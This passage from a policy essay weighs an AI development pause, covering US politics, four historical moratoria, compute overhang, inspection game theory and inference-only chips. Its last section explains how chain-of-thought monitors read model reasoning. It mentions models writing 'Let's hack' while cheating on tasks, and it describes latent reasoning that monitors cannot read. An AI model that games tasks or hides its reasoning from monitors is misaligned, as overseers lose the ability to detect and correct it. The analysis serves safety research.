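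Americans who want AI to slow down can't count on getting their way half the time. They are the majority in every poll, and Congress has recently become afraid of them on this issue. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted by NDTV Profit, thinks members will fear voters more than industry money. But supporters of a slowdown also face the Senate's 60-vote rule and a president who has spent the year opposing restrictions. Most people who would live with the outcome can't vote in the countries where the main frontier developers work.

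In China, government capacity has developed further than public deliberation. The government wrote binding rules sooner than the others and can stop a company without waiting for legislative debate, but citizens can't vote it out if they dislike how it uses that power. Time spent building a state's ability to halt AI development makes the state better able to choose, but whether the public also becomes better able to choose depends on how the public controls the state.

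### A pause that builds its own regulator

Supporters reply, with good reason, that a pause can itself create the missing institution. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two versions of such a pause. His March 2026 bill would block the construction of new data centres until lawmakers enacted AI regulations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, 2026). A second bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders says the data-centre moratorium would make room for "serious public debate and democratic oversight" (quoted in BeInCrypto, *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*).

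A pause would change the default. Development now continues unless Congress passes a law, so 41 senators can protect it by withholding their votes. If a pause ended only when new rules existed, inaction would extend it, and companies that now benefit from deadlock would start lobbying for a competent regulator. Some earlier moratoria did end in new rules, so the idea isn't far-fetched.

However, passing a pause would take the same 60 Senate votes and presidential signature as passing the regulations, so a coalition strong enough to halt frontier AI could probably create the regulator directly. Polls also suggest that mandatory standards would be an easier vote. The reply works better for a pause that begins some other way, perhaps as an emergency measure after an accident or as an agreement among companies that Congress then writes into law.

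The objection is that such a pause may serve the people who run it. Once a regulator decides whether the conditions for lifting the pause are met, companies need its permission to work, and a president who appoints its head could trade that permission for favours. Leading developers could shape the rules to suit themselves. Opponents of AI could also exploit the new default, since 41 senators could keep the March moratorium going for years by blocking every proposed regulation, including good ones. The public trusts few of the people likely to run a pause. Seventy-four percent of Americans have little or no trust in AI company leaders, according to the Quinnipiac poll, and the Los Angeles Times reports that 67 percent disapprove of Trump's handling of AI.

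Congress could limit these dangers by setting an end date and requiring a vote to renew the pause. It could also give a citizens' panel the right to a formal answer before each vote, which the Belgian panel would have needed to have any influence. Renewal votes would make elected members take responsibility for the pause each time. But they would also encourage companies to spend the pause lobbying for its expiry and preparing to accelerate, as Finke warned about any fixed term. Legislators would have to decide before the pause began what happens if they cannot agree on renewal, because the side favoured by that default would later have the votes to block a change.

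## How four earlier moratoria ended

Scientists and governments have halted other kinds of work because of danger or nuisance. Four well-known moratoria, on gene splicing, dangerous viruses, whaling and supersonic flight, bear on the claims that people can end an AI pause and that they use the time to learn and make rules. These moratoria ended so differently that they show what can happen to a halt but not how often, so they can't supply the probability of a permanent pause that the worked example depended on.

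### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment until they better understood the hazards or could stop the new molecules from spreading. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. Berg's group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

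About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, but that scientists should still defer the most dangerous experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The original moratorium had lasted seven months. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

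The scientists wrote these rules before they knew how dangerous the work was, and they learned that mostly after resuming it. In one later test, mice exposed to bacteria carrying a virus's DNA were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978. The learning was dependent, in Fisher and Hanemann's terms, and it took only a small amount of carefully contained work.

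Cambridge, Massachusetts, began its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976. The city council set it at three months, then extended it while a board of non-specialist residents questioned scientists on both sides. The board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. Unlike the Belgian panel on AI, these residents deliberated during a halt and helped decide how it ended.

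The recombinant DNA moratorium delayed a few laboratories by some months. The rules that followed burdened some laboratories more. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to produce human insulin in bacteria took its work to a British military laboratory to find strict enough containment. Genentech, which built the gene from chemicals and so avoided the strictest rules, produced human insulin first.

The guidelines have changed many times and are still in force. Institutions that receive NIH money must register a biosafety committee and report serious accidents within 30 days, according to NIH (2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural disease-causing agents (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

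### Dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to find out which mutations could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made bird flu more transmissible, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The government planned to lift the halt after it finished a broad review and adopted a policy. The halt covered about 20 projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue.

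The review produced a study of risks and benefits, several public meetings and a new procedure in which a government panel would vet the riskiest proposals. The first Trump administration lifted the halt in December 2017, after 38 months. So far this is close to what supporters of an AI pause want, because the government set a condition for resuming, did the work and then resumed.

The settlement lasted less than eight years. The panel examined only a handful of projects, and the Covid-19 pandemic persuaded many people that such research might already have caused a disaster. The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy that was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service records that the day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement took 441 days. Trump also paused funding until there was a "safer,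 more enforceable, and transparent policy", in the White House wording quoted by Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). NIH stopped accepting new applications, according to its *Implementation Update*.

The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the pause into a prohibition. Agencies may not fund work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible agent or a recreated extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. They may fund work that could only potentially have such an outcome, once an independent body finds that it falls outside the ban. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The new one potentially applies to any biological agent, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts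 Certain International Projects* (2026) explains.

The projects suspended in 2025 stay suspended until agencies write their guidance, for which the policy allows 180 days, and set up the review body. About half of the 40 projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research, says in the article that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Nobody knows what the suspended experiments would have found, but a halt aimed at pandemic viruses has stopped work with little connection to pandemics.

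### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Indigenous communities could still hunt whales, and whaling under scientific permits could continue. According to the Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, it acted because scientists knew too little about whale numbers to agree on safe catches, and because governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The rule (reproduced in California Coastal Commission 2010) called for an assessment "by 1990 at the latest", after which the Commission would consider setting other limits.

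The scientists finished late, after spending more than eight years developing a way to calculate safe catches from poor data. The Commission had accepted it by 1994. In 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* reported that commercial whaling might resume the following April, probably with minke whales.

However, the governments had agreed that nobody would use the new method until there was also a scheme for inspecting whaling ships. They negotiated over that scheme for twelve years, disagreeing about how many observers should travel on the ships, how to track the ships, who should pay, and whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed. In 2004 the chairman proposed a compromise that would have limited whaling to national waters for an initial period, perhaps five years. Some governments objected to any link between adopting the inspection scheme and lifting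 the moratorium.

In a Just Food article, the British minister Elliot Morley says he sees no need for whaling apart from some subsistence hunting, but will work towards a robust inspection scheme. Governments that never wanted whaling to resume were therefore helping to write the conditions for its return.

The voting rule favoured the governments that wanted to keep the whaling moratorium, because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. In 2005 Japan's proposal to lift it received 23 votes, with 29 against. Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* that a resolution calling the moratorium "no longer necessary" passed the next year by 33 votes to 32, but a simple majority couldn't lift it. With 65 governments voting, 17 were enough to keep it. In 2007 the Commission recognised that the talks had reached an impasse, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

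Since then the moratorium has acquired a new purpose. In 2018 the Commission declared that its role included restoring whales to their numbers before industrial whaling, a much higher standard than a safe catch requires. In 2024 it rejected another attempt to end the moratorium and adopted a resolution to strengthen it, as The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* reports. Morishita and Goodman (2011), in *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment*, argue from the Commission's documents that it never intended a permanent ban. Morishita represented Japan at the Commission, but the wording of the documents supports them. The moratorium has still become permanent in practice, although no one rewrote it.

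The losses from the whaling moratorium were modest. Some whalers lost their living, and the industry lost catches that the scientists' method might have allowed. But several whale species have recovered strongly, since time without heavy hunting was enough for their numbers to grow back. The halt was never complete. Norway and Iceland hunt under formal objections, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters, so the Commission no longer has any say over Japan's catch.

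### Supersonic flight

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Supersonic aircraft create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud crack, the sonic boom, and test flights in the 1960s and 1970s had caused a public backlash. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency restricted speed rather than the boom itself because researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. The agency foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without the boom reaching the ground, and it allowed test flights by special permit to demonstrate this, but it set no date for reviewing the ban.

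For half a century nothing required the FAA to reconsider the ban. It proposed noise rules for supersonic aircraft in 1990 and withdrew them four years later, saying it needed more research. It proposed rules again in 2020, after Congress told it to, and then turned to negotiating an international standard. Both proposals covered noise around airports and would not have changed the ban.

In February 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, because the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upwards at certain heights and speeds. In June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land, and within 13 months the agency proposed to allow any supersonic flight that raises air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. The ban was still in force in late August 2026, after the public comment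 period had closed, according to DLA Piper (2026). The FAA aims to finish this rule and another on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). Until both rules exist, manufacturers have no standard route to certifying a supersonic airliner.

The proposal avoids the question that led to the ban, which was how loud a boom the public should put up with. The FAA chose its limit so that the noise reaching the ground no longer resembles a boom, and NASA has compared the remaining rumble to background street noise. NASA is still studying the question with the X-59, an aircraft designed to make a quiet thump, but the proposed rule would forbid any thump above the limit.

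Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to see long commercial service, had to slow down over land. It stopped flying in 2003 because of high operating costs, according to The Tribune's *US plans return to supersonic flights; to reverse 53-year-old ban*. The US ban on overland supersonic flight closed routes across the continent, but it is unclear whether such an expensive aircraft would have filled its seats there. The FAA estimates that lifting the ban would save about $2.4 million, but that figure covers only the paperwork for permits.

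### What decided how long they lasted

| | Gene splicing | Dangerous viruses | Whaling | Supersonic flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide | Federal funding for some virus experiments | Commercial whaling by members of the Commission | Civil supersonic flight over the United States |
| Who could lift it | The scientists, then NIH | The US government | Three-quarters of the governments voting | The FAA |
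| Date or condition | Better knowledge of hazards, or ways to contain them | A completed review and a new policy | Assessment by 1990, and later an inspection scheme | None, though the reason was the lack of an acceptable boom level |
| What people learned or wrote | Containment rules; most knowledge of the danger came later | Study of risks and benefits, review procedure | Method for setting safe catches, never used | How to keep the boom off the ground |
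| Outcome | Ended after 7 months, with guidelines after 23 | Ended after 38 months; a new pause in 2025 became a funding ban in 2026 | In force after 40 years | In force after 53 years, repeal proposed |
| What people lost | Some months of research | Unknown findings, including on tuberculosis | Catches and some livelihoods | Fast flights over land |

The whaling moratorium was the only one of the four with a date in its text, and it has lasted 40 years. The date required governments to review the moratorium but didn't make it expire. The influenza researchers' 60-day halt and the Cambridge council's three-month halt would have expired unless someone extended them. Both lasted longer than planned, but each ended within about a year.

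A condition for lifting a moratorium helped when it specified work to be done and the people responsible wanted to finish it, as with the NIH guidelines and the 2014 review. The whaling governments also had such a condition, and the scientists met it, but the inspection scheme became another obstacle. The FAA never had to determine an acceptable level of sonic boom, and it hasn't done so in 53 years.

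The halts lasted anywhere from months to half a century. The size of the field explains little of that difference, since all four fields were small. The halts affected only a few laboratories, a few whaling countries and two airlines with Concordes.

The interests of the people who could end each halt fit the record better than the conditions set for ending it. The biologists who stopped in 1974 wanted to get back to work, and the agency that wrote their rules existed to fund research. Opponents of whaling held more than enough votes to block its return. The FAA answered to people who lived under flight paths, and after Concorde retired there were no supersonic airliners to approve. The FAA acted when companies had aircraft to test and a president took their side. Interests can also turn against a field, as they did when the government suspected virus research of causing a pandemic. Four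 cases can't separate the effect of interests from that of conditions, partly because the people with the interests also write the conditions.

A long halt may also last until the firms close and the specialists retire, leaving nobody to ask for its repeal. That may have happened with supersonic flight, although Concorde's costs probably mattered more.

### How far this applies to AI

A collective halt to frontier AI development faces obstacles that the 1974 moratorium did not, even though only a handful of companies build frontier models. Berg and his colleagues were asking other scientists to join them in putting off their own experiments, and hardly anyone could yet sell the results. The 2023 letter on AI came mostly from people outside the leading laboratories, which were already competing for customers. Genentech was founded two months before the NIH guidelines came out. The guidelines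 were a condition of NIH funding, so they never bound private companies, which followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills that would have bound everyone, but passed none of them.

The virus case has the same limit. The US government could stop the experiments it funded by withholding money, but AI companies raise their own. Even the 2026 virus policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law, as Jones Day (2026) also notes. Virus experiments outside the United States that Washington didn't fund could continue throughout, as AI development abroad could during a purely national pause.

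A permanent pause is less likely for AI than these precedents suggest, at least at first, because today's leading AI companies have far more money than whalers or Concorde's operators had. During the first years of a pause, governments would probably face more pressure to end it too early than to keep it too long. If the companies turned to other business, that pressure would fade, and the pause would be more likely to continue by default, as Barnett fears.

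The whaling case shows how a coalition can prevent a halt from ending. Some governments wanted better science and others wanted no whaling, so better science satisfied only the first group. Supporters of an AI pause are similarly divided. A safety test could satisfy those who fear losing control, but not those who object to lost jobs and surveillance or who never want a superintelligence. Voting rules also affect how easily a halt can end. The training limits in the MIRI draft treaty would be easier to loosen than the Commission's catch limits, because a simple majority of the treaty's council could do it. But each party could veto changes to the treaty's purposes, which is a stricter rule than the one that has kept the whaling moratorium in place.

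A compute threshold has the same weakness as the ban on supersonic flight, because it restricts something easy to measure instead of the harm itself. Once engineers could design aircraft that flew faster than sound without a loud boom, the ban was stopping flights that would have disturbed nobody. A compute threshold could likewise block harmless training runs if large models became safe. Unlike the flight ban, it could also be too loose, if better methods made small training runs dangerous.

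AI also moves much faster than any of these fields. Whale numbers change over decades, and stored viruses stay the same. After the 1974 moratorium began, biologists took seven months to hold a meeting and nearly two years to get official guidelines, even with a single agency in charge and almost no opposition. The virus review took more than three years. If an AI pause went as well as the 1974 moratorium, six months would be about long enough to agree on principles, and a year or two might produce rules for one country. Whaling governments spent twelve years on an inspection scheme and never finished it, so a pause that ends only when many countries agree on inspections could last much longer than its supporters intend.

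## What builds up while training is stopped

The biologists who paused their research in 1974 resumed it seven months later with much the same tools, but AI developers might return from a pause to far more powerful ones. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog suggests that many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier development. An overhang is the stock of chips and methods that accumulates unused during a pause and that developers could use all at once when it ends.

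### From fourfold to four hundredfold

If governments stop only the largest training runs, factories will still make AI chips, and companies will still buy them to serve customers. Engineers will still look for ways to get more from each chip, partly through small experiments that the pause allows. When the pause ends, a company can use all the new chips and methods in its first large training run.

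If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the first run after a one-year pause could use four times as much computation as the last run before the pause. After a two-year pause, it could use sixteen times as much. Better methods multiply the effect of this extra computation. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen months.

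| Length of pause | Growth from chips alone | With methods halving the need every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2× | 2.7× | 3.4× | 4.6× |
| One year | 4× | 7× | 11× | 21× |
| Two years | 16× | 52× | 128× | 446× |

Epoch AI's data end in 2023, before AI agents did much of the research, so methods may now improve faster than the table shows. A pause would probably slow this improvement, because researchers test new methods by training models with them. A pause that also limited algorithm research would slow it more.

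A company that never paused would also have sixteen times as much compute after two years. But it would have trained several models along the way, and researchers could have studied each one before the next. After a pause that doesn't limit chip production, the same growth would come in a single step.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much studying time this buildup removes. In his scenario, development that takes 18 months at full speed takes 11.2 months after a one-year pause at the start and 6.5 months after a two-year pause, even without better methods. The last and most dangerous part shrinks from about three months to about six weeks.

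If people learn about stronger systems mainly by studying slightly weaker ones, the jump destroys option value. In the worked example, a small trial launch was worth 81, and a pause followed by a full-scale launch was worth 45 + 40d, where d is the chance that research during the pause reveals the danger. If the jump rules out a trial, pausing beats a trial without a pause only when d is above 90 percent. Developers could still run a trial after a pause, but competitors all restarting at the same moment might be tempted to skip it.

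The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ended, and Bostrom lists such an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. But the growth in compute during a pause is also why an early pause lowered the risk in Gan's model, even when nobody learned anything. This benefit disappears if a 12-month pause starts after month 12.8. It also depends on Gan's assumption that a faster step is no more dangerous than a slower one. People who worry about overhang have good reason to doubt this, since a company in a hurry has less time to notice warnings.

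### The time left to answer a cheat

An overhang can also undermine a pause before it ends, because it strengthens anyone who breaks the rules. Gan considers a leading country and a follower whose AI is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has already developed. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

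T = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ months,

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research, all taken as constant. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the six-month lag suggests. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgment that it would take about 12 months. In his fuller model, which lets research speed up, diffusion then has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody has measured directly.

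If both countries pause, the gap between their AIs stays the same, but compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly restarted its programme on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. If it restarted after a year of compliance, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors who always discovered cheating within ten months would therefore discover it before the follower caught up if it restarted on the first day, but not if it restarted a year later.

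Gan then asks how long both countries would still want the agreement. In his example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1, and cheating without being caught in time 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the race, so if inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p. It stops being attractive once p reaches about 32 percent. Inspectors with less time have to work more intensively to reach that figure, and the cost of inspections to each country rises from 0.86 at the start of the pause to 1.8 after two years. Because the pause is worth only 1.5 more than the race, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth from month 18.9.

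| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, after which the planned 36-month pause ends too soon for cheating to succeed |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
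| Both countries do equally good safety research | 25.5 |

None of these dates predicts how long a real treaty would last. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He also treats being overtaken as a defeat in itself. In his scenario, a follower that cheats from the first month overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating therefore benefits a country only if it can exploit a temporary lead.

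The agreement may also fail at the start. In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments believed that, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by joining the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

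The direction of the effect depends much less on these choices. As long as compute grows and the gap stays fixed, a cheat needs less and less time to close it. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over those five years. Gan suggests inspection standards that tighten over time or an earlier scheduled restart. A LessWrong post, *AI breakout time*, proposes designing the pause around the time a country would need to break out of it, and cites the former nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. The post attributes that deal's collapse mostly to causes unrelated to this part of its design. In Gan's model, keeping the breakout time constant would require compute to stop growing.

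### Making the jump smaller

Supporters of a pause can reply that compute would not keep growing at the old rate, because companies buy chips partly to train stronger models. The blog Continuations says capital spending keeps compounding because no laboratory can slow down alone, and argues that a negotiated pause would leave all of them better off. Gan treats compute growth as fixed, but accepts that slowing development could change investment. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, it would grow fourfold during a two-year pause instead of sixteenfold.

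Research creates a large demand for chips, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that American AI companies can't get enough of them, so lower demand might at first shorten the queue. Companies have also committed to buying compute years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's compute agreements in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion. During a pause of a year or two, many chips would arrive because companies had already ordered them. Falling demand would do more to limit the overhang in a longer pause.

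Governments could also make companies restart in stages. The AI Futures Project suggests that, after a complete halt, governments require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models stronger. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise towards 25 percent once auditors had found rules that produced safety progress without much capability progress. The government would test the companies' unreleased models and adjust the shares if capability rose too fast.

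Cutting capability research from half of compute, the usual share in Gan's scenario, to 5 percent would offset tenfold growth in compute, which takes about 20 months if compute doubles every six months. After a one-year pause, the company would have 40 percent as much compute for capability research as before. After a two-year pause, it would have 60 percent more than before. The AI Futures Project also expects the safety research to advance capability about as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the limit would offset only about 14 months of growth. A longer pause would need a tighter limit at the end, and better methods would add to the jump in every case.

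Staging works only if someone still has authority over the companies after the pause. If a pause ends because an international agreement has collapsed, the leading country may face a rival developing AI at full speed, and the risk then depends heavily on the rule the leader follows. Gan estimates an 80 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race. If the leader instead spends 5 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety, the risk falls to 41 percent. If the leader follows a ceiling on its monthly risk, the overall risk rises to 97 percent, because the ceiling slows the leader late in development and lets the follower catch up when both have extremely dangerous models.

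Developers could use the accumulated chips for safety research, which would turn the overhang into an advantage. Gan proposes doing this research first and then following the original development path. In his two-country model, a 24-month mutual pause with safety research lowers the risk from 80 percent to 7 percent, but this assumes that once one country finishes, the other's AI is no longer a danger. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until its own development is complete, the risk is 79 percent with the pause and 99 percent without it.

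### Chips that run models but can't train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposes preventing the overhang at the chip factory. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. They call it a hardwired pause and imagine it lasting about ten years.

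The plan relies on the fact that a model's values stay fixed while it runs, whereas training has to keep changing them. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs, and its makers could also design it to run only models that had passed safety standards. The pause would work in four steps:

1. Governments find and register existing training-capable chips, and inspectors check that nobody is using them for frontier training.
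2. Factories stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only chips instead.
3. Once enough of the new chips exist, owners phase out the old ones.
4. Scientists keep access to some training-capable chips in internationally governed "preserves", where they declare their research and carry it out openly.

A few governments could enforce the second step because few companies can make the equipment. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by three members of the group, points out that only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. *We need a hardware moratorium now* similarly argues for controlling factories because data centres are easier to hide.

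Existing chips are harder to control. Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. If that gave too little assurance, owners would have to switch the chips off. Fithian thinks that violations large enough to matter would be hard to hide, since training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. He adds that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

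If the plan worked, training-capable chips would become scarcer during the pause. Developers who wanted to resume training would have to wait for factories to make more, so even a sudden political decision to restart would lead to a gradual return. The plan also weakens Gan's clock, because a cheat could not train on the growing stock of inference-only chips.

People would keep the benefits of existing models but give up a decade of improvements. Owners of expensive chips would have to replace them while they still worked. Mint warns that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. The developers might then lobby to prolong the pause, since ending it would let in competitors.

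Some inference-only chips would have a single approved model built into them. Taalas already makes such chips, and according to *AI baked into silicon*, it can adapt the design to a new model in about two months by altering two of roughly 100 metal layers. Companies have had little reason to buy these chips because they replace their models so often. A long pause would remove that problem. But if researchers found a flaw in an approved model, owners might have to replace the chip to correct the model's built-in values.

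Better training methods are a larger weakness, as the group's three members partly concede. They write that more efficient training could make cheating easier to hide, and that how long the pause can last depends on how quickly this happens. If methods kept improving for ten years at the slow end of Epoch AI's range, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 260. At the central rate, it would take three chips. Progress would almost certainly slow if nobody could train large models, but even a much slower rate would let a cheat succeed with far fewer chips than inspectors now have to look for.

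Inference-only chips could speed up the search for better methods. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that inference capacity has become one of the main determinants of the pace of AI progress because of reasoning models, agents and automated research. During a pause, agents running on permitted chips could write code and analyse experiments for years, and developers could use the results when training resumed. Unused methods could therefore keep accumulating even as the hardware overhang shrank.

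The plan also does little about models that are already dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if developers have already trained such models, governance has to focus on inference, and limits on training matter less. More inference chips would allow more copies of those models to run at once. The requirement to run only approved models would help if regulators were willing to refuse approval to models that companies were already selling.

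Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. The ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too, and Fithian says the verification tools will take time to become reliable. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, support developing such tools now even though they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms.

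### Measuring the overhang

Nobody has observed an overhang from a frontier AI pause, because the interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted only weeks. Several measurements would narrow the range of estimates without requiring a long pause.

Chip orders would show whether demand for chips falls when training stops. If companies that delayed training also cancelled or postponed deliveries, compute would grow more slowly during a pause than Gan assumes. If they used the chips to serve customers and ordered more, the estimate of sixteenfold growth over two years would be closer to correct.

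To learn how quickly methods would improve, researchers could train a model to the same standard every few months and record how much computation it took. Many kinds of pause would allow only small experiments, so researchers would need to compare methods found that way with methods found through frontier-scale experiments. They could use the difference to estimate how much halting large runs slows algorithmic progress.

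The effect on option value depends on how well people can predict a model's behaviour from smaller models. Developers could test this by training a series of models, each with four times the computation of the one before. Evaluators who had seen only the smaller models would predict the dangerous abilities of the larger ones, first one step ahead and then two, a sixteenfold increase in computation. If their predictions were nearly as good over two steps as over one, developers who made a large jump after a pause would lose little of what they could have learned from the intermediate models. If the predictions failed, developers would have reason to train those models even when they had enough chips to skip them.

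## Whether a halt to scaling would move research to less legible AI

If governments cap the compute that anyone may use for training, researchers and investors may move to kinds of AI that need less of it rather than wait for the pause to end. Critics worry that these would be less legible. This can mean that the models' reasoning is less readable, making it harder for people to follow how they reach their answers, or that the research is less visible, making it harder for the authorities to see who is doing it and roughly what they are doing. A company might build an unreadable model in a data centre that inspectors monitor closely, while an academic might build a readable one on a few chips that no inspector knows about.

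The claim has three steps:

1. A cap on compute raises the reward for methods that need less compute.
2. Some of those methods make a model's reasoning less readable, or need so few chips that nobody can see the research.
3. The change outlasts the pause, because developers won't give up a cheaper method once it works.

If all three are true, a pause removes an option it was meant to protect, the chance to build advanced AI that people can inspect.

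The claim is most persuasive to researchers who think that large language models will never transform the world by themselves. They think AI needs a better algorithm, perhaps one closer to the way a brain learns, which might need no more compute than GPT-4, or far less. By some estimates, a human brain performs fewer calculations per second than one good AI chip. Scaling and the search for new algorithms compete for the same people and budgets, so a halt to scaling could lead to the dangerous algorithm sooner.

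Sceptics reply that companies already want the most capable AI they can get, so they would be funding a more promising line of research if one existed, and a government is unlikely to steer them towards it by accident. They add that today's models speed up programming and experiments, so freezing them would slow every kind of research, including the search for a successor. The first reply is weaker, because scaling has given companies fairly predictable returns. That is a good reason to neglect a riskier approach even if it might pay better, and a cap removes that reason.

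### Why people can read today's models

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text is informative. A transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, passes each fragment of text through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers build on the results of earlier ones, but a result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as written text. When a problem takes more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model must therefore write down intermediate results and read them back. People can usually follow this text because models learn in pretraining to use words much as people do.

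A monitor, often another AI model, can read the chain of thought and flag suspicious passages. Models caught cheating on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Reading the chain of thought also helps after an incident. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

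A model's written reasoning shows only part of its computation. On hard tasks a model needs to write its reasoning down, but on easier ones it only tends to, so the absence of anything suspicious in its reasoning on an easy task is little evidence of safety. Even on a hard task, the written part may look harmless while the rest of the computation stays inside the network. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate measures for how easily a reader can follow the text and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. A model could keep writing perfect English and still score worse on the second measure.

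A model that reasoned in internal numerical states wouldn't need to write out its reasoning. In a looped transformer, for example, a piece of text passes through the same block of layers several times before the model produces the next word. Researchers sometimes call the block's output "neuralese", because the next pass can use it but people can't read it. A brain-inspired design might go further, since a brain keeps a running internal state for as long as it works on something and never has to put it into words. If an AI system worked that way, monitors would see only its inputs, its actions and whatever it reported about itself.

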